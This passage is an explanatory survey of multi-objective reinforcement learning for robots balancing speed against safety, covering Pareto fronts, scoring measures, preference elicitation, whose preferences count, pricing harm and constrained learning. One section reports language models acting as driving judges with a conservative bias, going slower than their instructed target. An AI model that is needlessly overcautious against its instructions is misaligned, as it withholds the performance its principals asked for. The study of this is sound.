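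To carry out the owner's choice, the robot tracks how much of the chosen vector remains. If the owner picks (7, −5) and the robot drives fast first, it subtracts (6, −5), which leaves (1, 0). It then looks up (1, 0) in the half-time set and drives slowly.

Because the algorithm discards only dominated vectors, it can find the whole front of deterministic policies, including points in a dent. If A, B and C are the available policies, it keeps B. This explains why it did so much better than weighted sums in Shah and Jeewa's treasure hunt. However, it can need a lot of memory, since twenty successive two-way choices can produce up to 2²⁰, or about a million, vectors. If an action can lead to either of two states with ten vectors each, the robot has to consider 100 combinations. The method also needs a short list of actions, which rules out most motor control.

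### Walking along the exact front

For small problems with known transition probabilities, an algorithm by Li and colleagues computes the exact Pareto front of policies that may randomise. It relies on their result that neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ by the action in a single state. The algorithm finds a first corner by solving one single-objective decision problem with any positive weights on the objectives. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state and drops the dominated ones. Next, it builds the convex hull of the current policy and the remaining ones, and keeps the faces that lie on the Pareto front. It adds the corners of those faces to a queue and repeats these steps at each one until the queue is empty.

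Starting from (4, 8.5) in the two-state problem, the neighbours are (6.5, 8) and (10, 2.5). Moving to (6.5, 8) loses 0.2 on the second objective for each unit gained on the first, while moving to (10, 2.5) loses 1, so the next point on the front is (6.5, 8). The next step leads to (12.5, 2), where the front ends. The walk finds these policies by solving one decision problem and running a few evaluations that take little compute, whereas linear support solved five decision problems.

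The advantage grows with the size of the problem. With eight states and seven actions there are 7⁸, or 5,764,801, deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours. Li and colleagues tested problems with five and eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives, and their algorithm found every face of the front. A benchmark that compared all deterministic policies took exponentially longer as the number of actions grew. In a second test, with four objectives, linear support also slowed much more than the walk.

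These problems are tiny compared with controlling a robot that has continuous positions and speeds. The algorithm needs a full table of transition probabilities, and the researchers leave estimated probabilities to future work.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove similar results for tasks that run indefinitely and count the average cost per step. They also give a formula for mixing two neighbouring policies. To get a share b of the first policy's results, the agent should take the first policy's action, in the one state where the two differ, with probability

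α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the agent spends in that state under each policy. Suppose a fast and a slow policy differ only at one junction. The robot spends 20% of its time there under the fast policy and 10% under the slow one. To land halfway between their results, it must choose the fast action on two thirds of its visits, not half.

Luo and Pappas also prove that when a non-linear scoring rule is applied to average results and always rewards improvement on any objective, the best policy is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. For speed and safety, two are enough. They apply their theory to a sensor that decides when to transmit, not to a robot. In the sensor problem, every corner of the front is a simple threshold policy, so they can compute the exact front without solving any decision process.

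### How to score a set of policies

On larger problems nobody knows the true front, so researchers compare approximations with numerical measures. The most common is hypervolume, the area or volume that the policies dominate, bounded by a reference point. With the reference point at (0, −12), which is worse than all three policies, A, B and C cover an area of 60. C contributes a strip 2 deliveries wide and 12 collisions high (24), B adds a strip 4 wide and 6 high (24), and A adds one 6 wide and 2 high (12).

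Expected utility is the average, over all weights, of the best score that the set offers. Sparsity measures the gaps. In Hu and Luo's version, one sorts the results on each objective, squares the distances between neighbours, adds them up and divides by the number of policies minus one. Lower sparsity is better. The measures disagree about which policy the delivery robot can spare:

| Policies in the set | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
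|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | 3.5 | 52 |
| A and C | 44 | 3.5 | 200 |
| A and B | 48 | 1.8 | 52 |
| B and C | 48 | 1.8 | 52 |

Hypervolume drops to 44 without B but only to 48 without C, so the set with no collision-free policy scores higher. Hypervolume measures area, and C adds little because it makes few deliveries. The ranking also depends on the reference point. If the designer moves it from 0 to −1 deliveries an hour, dropping B leaves 56 and dropping C leaves 54, which reverses the order. Changing units doesn't affect the order, because it multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor.

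Expected utility falls when C is removed, because owners who care about safety lose a lot. Including B does not raise it, because the calculation uses a weighted sum for every owner. The result also depends on the choice of units. If the designer counts collisions in tens, removing C lowers expected utility only from 5.55 to 5.51, because A is then the best policy for most weights.

Sparsity doesn't change when C is removed. A set of two almost identical reckless policies would have a sparsity near zero, the best possible value. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* therefore treats sparsity as secondary to hypervolume and expected utility. None of the three measures replaces stating the lowest collision rate in the set and the number of deliveries made by the policy that achieves it.

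### Improving a population of policies

Hu and Luo train eight neural-network policies in parallel and choose the weights for each update from the policy's own gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises an objective fastest. With gradients g₁ for speed and g₂ for safety, the weight on speed is

α₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|²

limited to the range from 0 to 1. This makes the combined gradient as short as possible, and the combined direction then improves every objective if any direction can.

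Suppose a controller has two parameters, with speed gradient g₁ = (2, 0) and safety gradient g₂ = (−1, 1). Equal weights give the direction (0.5, 0.5), which improves speed but leaves safety unchanged. The formula gives α₁ = 0.4 and the direction (0.2, 0.6), which improves both at the same rate. When the combined gradient is zero, no small change improves both objectives, and the policy may be on the Pareto front.

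To spread the policies out, the algorithm divides the space of results into sectors and picks one of the best policies at random from each. After the first third of training, half of the updates go to the policies at the ends of the front and those on either side of its largest gaps. The algorithm pushes the policies on either side of a gap towards each other.

Hu and Luo tested their method on seven simulated robots, with six runs each, and it had the highest average hypervolume on all seven. On a two-legged walker it reached 5.74 million, against 4.85 million for PGMORL, an earlier population method that predicts which updates will help. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the scores were 5.79 and 5.78 million, and that difference is well within the variation between runs. Without the gap-filling step, sparsity on the walker was about 13 times worse.

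The algorithm stores every non-dominated policy it finds, so it would keep a policy like B if training produced one. But its updates follow weighted gradients, which don't steer training toward dents in the Pareto front. Hu and Luo suggest Chebyshev scoring as a future remedy. Most of their tasks trade speed against energy use. Staying upright earns points on both objectives, so the tests have no separate safety goal.

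### One network for all weights

A population stores one network per policy, which can mean thousands of networks when there are three or more objectives. A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the weights as an extra input. During training, the algorithm draws weights at random, runs the network with them, and adjusts it to raise the score under those weights. Afterwards, the owner can change the trade-off by changing the weights. What the network learns for one set of weights also helps with similar ones, so it doesn't need a full training run for each set.

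MORLAX, the algorithm in Janwani and Novoseller's MO-Playground, uses a variant called a hypernetwork, whose output is the parameters of another network:

policy parameters = M f(w) + b

Here f is a small network that turns the weights into a list of features, and M and b are learned constants. A second hypernetwork produces the critic, which estimates the return on each objective. In every round, MORLAX draws a handful of weight vectors and runs many simulations of each in parallel on a graphics processor. It then updates both hypernetworks from the pooled results. Using a few weight vectors with many simulations each often worked better than using thousands of different vectors, probably because averaging over simulations with the same weights reduces noise.

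Janwani and Novoseller compared MORLAX with HYPER-MORL, a similar method that runs on ordinary processors, and with AMOR, a conditioned network that already used graphics processors. They trained all three on the same desktop computer and used the lowest final hypervolume as the target.

| Simulated robot | HYPER-MORL (seconds) | AMOR (seconds) | MORLAX (seconds) | MORLAX's speed-up over HYPER-MORL |
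|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 4,955 | 54 | 144 | 34 times |
| Walker | 4,454 | 1,420 | 143 | 31 times |
| Ant | 13,339 | 1,772 | 506 | 26 times |
| Hopper | 12,728 | 1,013 | 53 | 239 times |
| Humanoid | 25,050 | 1,365 | 92 | 271 times |

The largest speed-up, on the humanoid, is partly due to a low mark of 0.74 million, because HYPER-MORL did badly there. MORLAX reached that mark in 92 seconds but took 31 minutes to reach its own best of 5.45 million, which is still 13 times faster than HYPER-MORL's seven hours and a far better result. On the cheetah, where the tasks and the physics are simple, AMOR reached the mark first. Most of MORLAX's gain over HYPER-MORL there came from hardware, since MORLAX simulated about 23 times as many steps per second.

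The six-objective demonstration was run only in simulation, using a model of BRUCE, a humanoid with 16 motorised joints. The objectives were following the commanded speed, following reference joint movements, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. None of them measured falls or collisions. Training took two hours and 11 minutes, and the researchers plotted the results of 30,720 policies from the finished network. Policies that swung their arms also walked faster and used energy more efficiently, which an engineer using one fixed set of weights might have missed. MORLAX uses weighted sums, so it approximates a convex coverage set.

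*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* replaces the weighted sum with the smooth Chebyshev score. For problems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that each set of positive weights has exactly one best value vector under this score. Every point on the front has weights that select it, and the selected point moves gradually as the weights change, provided no weight gets close to zero. A designer could therefore reach a mixture of A and C directly, without the jump that weighted sums cause at w = 0.5.

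Its algorithm, CMDPI, repeats two steps. First, it computes temporary weights by applying the chain rule to the Chebyshev score at the policy's current results. Then it improves the policy for the single reward formed with those weights, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. This leads to an exponential update like MO-MPO's.

CMDPI's distance from the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k rounds. Its penalty disappears once the policy stops changing, so it doesn't shift the final result off the Pareto front, unlike the permanent bonus for randomness in Lu and colleagues' CAPQL.

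In a test with four states, two actions and 100 sets of weights, weighted sums returned only the corners of the front, CAPQL's results were biased, and CMDPI covered the front more evenly. The researchers then compared a neural-network version of CMDPI with five other methods on eight benchmark tasks, with eight runs each. Its average rank on hypervolume was 1.75, clearly ahead of the next best at 3.00, a simpler variant from the same paper. On expected utility it ranked 3.12, against 3.38 for the best method from outside the paper, and the margins of error overlap. For continuous-control tasks, the researchers considered the full update too delicate to implement and used the simpler variant. This variant tied for first on hypervolume among methods that don't learn a model of the environment. Among three methods that do, it came first and GPI-PD, an extension of Alegre and colleagues' algorithm,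 came last.

The proofs cover the exact algorithm, not the neural network, and they concern average results for policies that may randomise. The method can cover the whole front for such policies, but B isn't on that front.

### Safe behaviour at weights the network rarely saw

A conditioned network accepts any weights, including ones that rarely came up in training. If an algorithm draws weights uniformly, as MORLAX does by default, the chance that safety gets a weight above t is (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹ with n objectives. For a weight above 0.9, that is 10% with two objectives but one in 100,000 with six. With six objectives, the network therefore gets almost no training on the weights that an owner who cares almost entirely about safety would choose.

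MORLAX has an option that always includes the extreme weights, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), among each round's draws. This guarantees practice at the ends of the range, but with all the weight on safety, deliveries add nothing to a delivery robot's score, so parking forever scores as well as C. The useful cautious policies need a small positive weight on deliveries, and a designer who wants them should draw such weights more often.

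The closest test of unfamiliar weights comes from Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their network, FP2, learns from 1.8 million recorded demonstrations in six simulated movement tasks, without acting in the tasks itself. Given the weights, it turns random noise step by step into a sequence of states and actions. It trains first on all the training data, then further on the best trade-offs in that data. To test generalisation, the researchers removed 30% of the data, leaving out whole ranges of weights.

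An alignment score measured how closely FP2's results matched the missing weights. It compares the direction of each result with that of a good reference result, where 1 means the same direction and 0.5 means a right angle. FP2 scored 0.97 or more on four of the six tasks, but 0.85 on a four-legged robot and only 0.54 on a hopping leg with two objectives. Another 1,000 training steps on data from the missing ranges raised these two scores to 0.91 and 0.60. So the network usually handled the missing weights well, but on the hopping leg its results largely failed to follow them, even after the extra training.

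On the hopping leg, the second stage of training raised hypervolume from 2.01 to 2.08 (in tens of millions) while alignment fell from 0.92 to 0.56. Hypervolume did not reflect the drop in alignment because it depends only on which results appear somewhere in the set, not on which weights produced them. A delivery network that returned A to owners who asked for safety and C to owners who asked for speed would have the same hypervolume as one that got both right. This swap would lower expected utility from 3.5 to −1.5, provided the tester scores the policy that the network actually returns for each weight.

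The tasks that Yang and colleagues used for this test don't include a crash objective, so their results can't show whether safe behaviour survives. A designer can partly check this with a simple sweep through the weights. With two objectives, raising the weight on safety can never make the best policy less safe, so if collisions rise with the safety weight by more than chance would explain, the network is failing for at least one of those weights. The sweep needs many runs at the cautious end, where collisions are rare, and it can't detect a network that is too reckless at every setting. A company that relies on C could also store it as a separate, fixed policy, so that its safest mode doesn't depend on how well a network generalises.

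## Who chooses the weights, and how

Even if a network accepts any weights, someone has to choose them. The delivery robot's owner can do this before, during or after training, and the timing determines how much the owner knows at that point.

### Before, after or during training

An owner who chooses a weight before training can't see the behaviour it will produce. Choosing from a finished set of policies avoids that problem, but the set can be too large for anyone to compare them all, as with the 30,720 policies that Janwani and Novoseller plotted for their humanoid.

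In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis from Delft, Zeng (2025) has the user choose between policies during training. In each round the algorithm shows the non-dominated policies found so far, the user picks a favourite, and the algorithm then searches only for policies that improve on it. The user can also return to an older policy outside the current search area. The method tended to reach the preferred policy sooner than ordinary multi-policy training when the user cared mostly about one objective. But it could get stuck at a policy that no small change would improve, even though better ones existed elsewhere. The tests used a formula in place of a real user, so they don't show whether people would choose consistently over many rounds.

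### What a comparison reveals

An owner who can't name a weight can usually still say which of two runs is better. Suppose the owner prefers C to A. If a weighted sum describes the owner's preferences, C must have the higher score:

2w > 22w − 10, so w < 0.5

One answer is enough here, because C scores highest at every weight below 0.5. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) describes the general procedure. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and the questions stop when all remaining weights lead to the same solution.

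Finding the weight for the robot with a speed dial takes more questions. At setting d, the robot makes d deliveries an hour and has d²/10 collisions per run. If the owner prefers setting 4 to setting 6, their weight on deliveries is below 0.5. If they also prefer 4 to 2, the weight is above 0.375, so their best setting lies between 3 and 5. Asking them to compare 3 with 5 then halves that range.

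The owner with the permit rule prefers B to both A and C, and no weight fits both preferences. A designer can infer from this contradiction that the owner either made a mistake or doesn't value results by a weighted sum.

### The standard model of noisy answers

People do make mistakes, so most methods don't rule out a weight because of one answer. They use the Bradley–Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2:

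P(1 over 2) = exp(w · G₁) / ( exp(w · G₁) + exp(w · G₂) )

G₁ and G₂ are the vector returns of the two runs. The probability of choosing a run depends only on the gap between their scores. At w = 0.45, C scores one point more than A, so the owner should choose C 73% of the time. At w = 0.3, the gap is four points and the probability of choosing C is 98%.

The algorithm finds the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. If the owner picks C in seven out of ten comparisons with A, the estimate is w = 0.46. If the owner picks C all ten times, the estimate drops to zero, because lowering w always makes that result more probable. An owner with a mild but steady preference for C would get a weight of zero on deliveries, so the questions have to cover many different pairs.

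This form of the model assumes that utility is linear, that the person's preferences stay the same, and that errors depend only on the gap in scores, measured in whatever units the designer picked. The linearity assumption matters most. Given the permit owner's two answers, the model returns w = 0.5 and treats each answer as a mistake that had a 27% chance of happening. At that weight, A and C tie and B scores lower than both, so the owner will never get B. Asking the same two questions a thousand times would give the same estimate.

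*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks a person which of two runs is better under a given set of weights, and accepts "can't tell" as an answer. The answers show what each objective consists of, which helps when nobody has written down a reward for each one, but they don't show which weights the person would choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) objects that such questions put an extra burden on the person answering.

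### Tests with people and robots

Choi, Dance and colleagues at NAVER LABS, a South Korean technology company, ran an early study in a café (*Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, 2020). They trained one network to drive a robot under seven adjustable settings, including its top speed, the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, and the shortest acceptable time to collision with another robot or person.

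Five participants, three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers, then agreed that a robot delivering drinks should move at about walking speed, seldom change direction and keep its distance from people. After they judged simulated runs, a neural network learned to score the settings from 100 comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model but without requiring the score to be a weighted sum. The best settings had a top speed of 1.04 metres per second and a collision penalty of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

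The participants preferred these settings to random ones in 27 of 30 further simulated comparisons and in 28 of 30 comparisons of videos from a real café. Random settings are a weak baseline, since many of them would be bad for any café, and the participants didn't compare the result with settings an engineer had tuned by hand. The five had also agreed on their wishes beforehand, so the study is little help in deciding what to do when people disagree.

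*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of finding the weights for a simulated household robot that searched for objects under five objectives. One objective was safety, which meant avoiding collisions and places where the robot could get stuck. People supplied demonstrations and comparisons for five scenarios, such as a search while a child is asleep, and ChatGPT proposed weights from a written instruction. The researchers scored each set of weights by how closely its direction matched that of weights chosen by experts, with 1 for a perfect match. Five participants then judged whether runs made for their own scenario suited it better than runs made for another. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

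| Method | Input | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 run | 0.71 | 56% |
| Comparing single runs | 50 answers | 0.36 | 55% |
| Comparing single runs | 500 answers | 0.90 | not tested |
| Comparing groups of two runs | 25 answers | 0.94 | 65% |
| Comparing groups of five runs | 10 answers | 0.86 | 59% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning step by step | 1 instruction | 0.61 | 60% |

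Comparing groups worked best, probably because a person can see a robot's style more clearly in several runs than in one. Equal weights for everybody provide a baseline for the similarity scores. With five objectives, they would always score at least 0.45, and would score 0.63 if the experts had split their weight evenly between two objectives. So 50 comparisons of single runs did worse than ignoring the user, and ChatGPT's best result was about as good as equal weights would be in the two-objective case. The single-run comparisons also gave the most lopsided weights of any method, as the Bradley–Terry estimate tends to do when there are few answers and they agree.

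Hwang and colleagues say that they assume fixed, linear preferences and leave other kinds to future work. Their study used five judges and no real robot, so it is better evidence about how to ask people for their preferences than about how satisfied owners would be.

Engineers can also adjust the weights while watching the machine, without answering questions. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) did this at Disney Research with a two-legged robot character that has 20 joints. They trained one network to imitate recorded movements under seven objectives, including foot position, speed and smoothness. Training took about five days per character on one graphics card.

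When the robot danced with equal weights, its joints shook much more than they had in simulation. Raising the weight on smoothness reduced the shaking without any retraining. A double pirouette was harder, because no fixed weights suited the whole movement. The robot needed a high weight on speed at the start to build up its spin and a higher weight on smoothness at the end to come out of it cleanly. Finding these weights took about a day of experiments on the real robot. Tuning them by retraining would have been impractical, because each attempt would have taken five days.

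At equal weights, the adjustable network earned less reward than a network trained only for equal weights, although the researchers suspect that longer training would narrow the gap. They also trained a second network to choose the weights from moment to moment, which cut the average joint error in simulation from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees. The Disney study is good evidence that weights chosen after training can transfer to hardware. But experts chose those weights, and the objectives covered movement quality, with no term for harm to others.

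### Language models as advisers

Language models could spare users most of this work. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a driver's words with corrections at the steering wheel. A correction alone is ambiguous, because steering away from a traffic cone may also take the car away from a puddle. If the driver says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model marks which features the remark is about, proposes a change μ to each weight, and reports how confident it is. Under the paper's assumptions, the most probable change to a weight is

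change = (Δ + μ/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

Δ is how much the correction changed that feature of the drive. The variance σ² is small when the language model is confident. A vague remark makes σ² large, so the change in the weight depends almost entirely on the correction at the wheel. τ² is large only for features that the driver mentioned. For other features it is close to zero, so the weight hardly changes.

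In simulated driving and robot manipulation, QuickLAP estimated the weights with over 70% less error than methods that used only the corrections or combined the two signals by simpler rules. Participants in two user studies also preferred it. But the reward is a weighted sum, so a driver with a threshold in mind has the same problem as the permit owner.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, use a language model instead of people to compare pairs of walks by a four-legged robot, one criterion at a time. A criterion might be a plain-language description of good balance. In four simulated environments, the resulting policies did as well as or better than policies trained on expert-designed rewards. But the method then combines the criteria into a single reward, so someone or something still has to set their weights.

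A language model that judges driving can introduce its own trade-off between speed and safety. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, tested two small models on simulated motorways. Gemma3-12B, driving by itself, finished 94% of its runs on one road without a collision, against 79% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. However, it scored only 0.05 for speed, against the trained agent's 0.64, on a scale where 0 means 20 metres per second and 1 means 30. When the language models scored actions during the agent's training, the results generally fell between these extremes.

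Anvar and colleagues call this a systematic conservative bias, since their instructions set a target of 30 metres per second where safe. The instructions also told the models to put safety first and let them slow down when unsure, so some of the caution may come from following them. Caution didn't always bring safety. The other model, Qwen3-14B, avoided collisions in only 31% of its runs on a merging road. Both models were small even for 2025, and larger ones may do better. A company that uses a language model to set weights should still measure the resulting collision penalty, because the wording of the instructions doesn't determine it.

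### Whose preferences count

All these methods begin with a user whose preferences the robot should satisfy. For a robot on a public street, deciding who counts as the user may matter more than deciding how to question them.

Faster delivery gets customers their parcels sooner, and they bear almost none of the collision risk. The company earns more per hour and pays for some of the damage, but only if the victims complain. Pedestrians can get hurt and gain nothing. Passengers in a self-driving car share the danger, but unlike cyclists, they have seat belts and a steel frame. Regulators don't save time or risk injury themselves, and they have a duty to all the other groups. In QuickLAP, the driver can turn the wheel or speak up, but the road workers behind the cones, who have the most to lose, can do neither.

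Pooling everyone's answers doesn't solve the problem. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* reviews several results from 2024 on using one reward to represent many people. Such a reward can fit the majority and ignore a minority with opposite wishes. A reward learned with the Bradley–Terry model can even violate a preference that everybody shares. If people differ in ways that aren't in the algorithm's input, the model in effect combines their answers by a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

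The delivery robot shows why this matters. Suppose 60% of the people asked are customers with a weight of 0.55 on deliveries, who rank A first, C second and B last. The other 40% are residents with a weight of 0.3, who rank C first, B second and A last. If the company asks only about A and C, A wins by 60 to 40. If it also asks about B, each option gets one point per person for every option it beats:

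| Policy | Points from 60 customers | Points from 40 residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 140 |

C now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and nobody ranks B first. Whoever picks the video clips or decides how many residents to invite can therefore influence the outcome.

The algorithm in *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward from each "teacher", so an experienced operator can judge safety while somebody else judges whether the robot has put an object in the right place. It then trains a set of policies with different weights on the teachers. Each stakeholder picks a policy from the finished set, and the algorithm never learns the weights from the teachers' feedback. On simulated benchmark tasks, the algorithm gave better results than existing methods.

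Letting each stakeholder choose a trade-off between speed and safety works if each can have a separate robot. On a shared pavement, the customer and the pedestrian are choosing for the same robot, which can run only one policy at a time. Keeping the rewards separate shows where they disagree, but someone with authority over the street still has to settle the disagreement.

### Putting a price on harm

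One way to choose the weight on safety is to use a price that a public body has already set. Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide, for example, whether a safer junction is worth building. Economists express this as the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of about $13 million in recent years, and Britain's Department for Transport about £2 million.

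A robot's designer could use such a figure to set the weights instead of guessing. Suppose an hour saved is worth $20. The 20 seconds that fast mode saves are then worth 11 cents, and at $13 million per death, fast mode is worthwhile only if it kills someone on fewer than one in about 117 million trips. At these values, one death counts as much as 650,000 hours of delay, or 74 years. The earlier penalty of 1,000 points treated a crash as equal to 17 minutes of delay. Not every crash is fatal, but a company would find it hard to defend a difference of that size in public.

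An outsider can also easily check a price in money by comparing the implied price per death with the official one, but can't tell whether a safety weight of 0.3 is reckless. A designer who refuses to name a price still sets one through the indifference point, because every robot that moves creates some risk.

There are good objections to this approach. The official values differ about fivefold between the United States and Britain, so they reflect national methods and political choices as well as what people want. Willingness to pay also rises with income, and governments usually apply one average to everyone to avoid valuing poorer people's lives less. If a company calculated its own values street by street, its vehicles could drive faster in poor districts.

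The figures also come from people's choices about small risks to themselves, often in return for higher wages. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot made no such choice and received no payment. The sum can show that the total benefit exceeds the total harm, but that doesn't give the company a right to impose the harm on others. Some people would go further and reject any exchange of deaths for convenience, though taken literally that would also rule out ordinary traffic.

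A constant price per collision is also a weighted sum, so it can't select B or treat a seventh collision on the same street as worse than the first. Official values are most useful for setting a lower bound on the penalty for serious harm and for auditing a finished robot, but they don't determine who may expose whom to danger.

### Settings for users and settings for everyone

It seems reasonable to let users change the settings that mainly affect themselves, such as how smoothly their car accelerates or how close their household robot comes to them. Settings that shift danger onto other people need approval from someone who represents those people. In their study, Hwang and colleagues suggest putting all the weight on time and none on safety for a user in a hurry. In an empty house, the robot might break the user's vase, but with a toddler on the floor, the same setting would give it no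 penalty for hitting the child.

De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, build this division into the reward. Progress towards the goal and a 1,000-point penalty for any collision always have a weight of 1. The user can divide the remaining weight among three matters of style: saving time, keeping away from the person nearby, and imitating a demonstrated path. The researchers scripted the demonstration themselves, as a circle around the person one metre away, and did not test the system with users' own preferences.

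The researchers ran the robot in simulation 100 times at each of 33 settings, and it reached its goal every time without a collision. With 3,300 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 1,100. They then tried the policy on two real robots, a small Turtlebot and a Toyota service robot. Both avoided collisions, including with a person walking towards them. A tracking system gave the robots the person's exact position, which they would not have on a street.

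But even when the weight on collisions is fixed, the user's choice of style changes how much delay the collision penalty is equivalent to. The robot takes five steps a second and loses 10 points per step when all the adjustable weight is on saving time, so the collision penalty equals 20 seconds of delay. With a tenth of the weight on time, it equals 200 seconds. This comparison leaves out the points for the rest of the route, which a crash also forfeits. De Heuvel and colleagues saw a related effect in their tests. When the user asked for more distance from the person, the robot passed closer to other obstacles, which increased the risk there.

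The learning algorithm also affects how often agents collide. Two simpler agents trained with the same fixed penalty collided in 53% and 44% of their runs. A regulator who approved only the reward function would have approved those agents too.

Other designs protect certain behaviour more directly. *PCHC* (2026) applies a user's weights to a humanoid's adjustable objectives but enforces the essential task requirements at every setting. The Disney network includes the same bonus for staying upright in each of its seven objectives. Since the weights add up to 1, the bonus keeps its full value whatever the user chooses. The NAVER robot stops whenever it predicts a collision within one second, even if the user sets the collision penalty to zero.

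A company could also let users make a robot more cautious than the approved setting but never less. This would protect pedestrians from an impatient customer, but caution can cause problems for other people. A delivery robot that moves slowly along a narrow pavement blocks wheelchairs, and a car doing 20 metres per second on a fast motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, the household robot found its object in 60% of runs with equal weights but in only 50% when safety had priority, although finding the object was supposed to be a basic expectation at every setting. The company should therefore test the whole range it offers users, including the cautious end, and lock any setting that makes the robot worse for people who did not choose it.

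## Safety as a limit instead of a weight

A company can avoid setting a weight on collisions by setting a maximum. It might allow the robot five collisions per run and ask for as many deliveries as possible within that limit. Researchers model such a problem as a constrained Markov decision process, which has an ordinary reward r, a separate cost signal c and a cap d on the expected total cost:

maximise E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] subject to E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ d

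Designers can leave the discount factor out of the cost, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel did in the experiments for *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), so that a late collision counts as much as an early one.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual method turns the cap back into a weight, but the algorithm finds the weight. Let D(π) be a policy's deliveries per hour and N(π) its collisions per run. The method combines them in a function called the Lagrangian:

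L(π, λ) = D(π) − λ × (N(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or positive and sets how much each collision lowers L. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L also has the highest D − λN. This is equivalent to a weighted sum with weight w = 1/(1 + λ) on deliveries, and any standard algorithm can maximise it.

For a policy within the cap, N − d is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as D. The highest L at any λ is therefore an upper bound on the deliveries possible within the cap, and the best λ is the one that makes this bound as low as possible. These are the values of L for the three delivery policies with a cap of five collisions:

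| λ | A | B | C | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The bound is lowest at λ = 1, where A and C tie, as they did at w = 0.5. The robot can reach this bound by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and C, which averages 7 deliveries an hour and exactly 5 collisions.

An algorithm can find the right λ without knowing the policies in advance. After each batch of runs it applies

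λ ← max(0, λ + η × (N − d))

where η is a step size. The price of a collision rises while the robot breaks the cap and falls while the robot is below it. With η = 0.06 and a start at λ = 0, the robot follows A for four batches while λ climbs to 1.2. It then switches to C, which brings λ down to 0.9, and the robot returns to A. From then on it alternates between A and C. It averages five collisions per run in the long term, although no batch ever has five.

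With a cap of six, A raises λ by 0.24 per batch and C lowers it by 0.36, so the robot uses A in 60% of batches and averages 8 deliveries an hour. If the company rules out randomising and switching, the best policy within this cap is B, with 6 deliveries. But L for B is 6 at every λ, while the higher of the values for A and C is always at least 8, so B does not maximise L at any λ. To get B, the company would have to take a set of finished policies, such as the one Pareto Q-learning produces, and compare each policy with the cap.

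### When the multiplier gives the right answer

The difference between the lowest upper bound and the best result within the cap is the duality gap. In the delivery example, the bound equals the best result with randomising, so the gap for fixed policies is the difference between the last two columns:

| Cap on collisions | Best fixed policy (deliveries per hour) | Best with randomising (deliveries per hour) |
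|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is always zero if the agent may use any stochastic policy, the rewards are bounded, and at least one policy stays strictly below every cap (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the fact that the values stochastic policies can reach form a convex set. A graph of the best result against the cap therefore never gets steeper as the cap rises, and λ is its slope. In the last column above, each additional permitted collision allows one more delivery an hour, so λ is 1. The column for fixed policies rises in jumps, so no single slope describes it.

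Paternain and colleagues also show that using a neural network loses little, provided the network can closely approximate any policy. If the network's action probabilities are always within ε of the ideal ones, the shares of discounted time spent on each state and action are off by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

The theorem assumes that one set of transition probabilities applies throughout. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample for agents that must perform well under the worst of several possible models. The duality gap in this example is zero only when the models agree. A designer who wants a robot to stay within its cap on both dry and icy streets therefore can't rely on the multiplier to find the best policy.

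### Why the multiplier overshoots

Neural networks change gradually, so a robot keeps driving fast for a while after the multiplier λ has risen, and λ climbs too far. Stooke and colleagues explain this with control theory. The plain update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control, so λ is still low when collisions have just begun to rise and still high after they have fallen. As a result, the collision rate swings above and below the cap.

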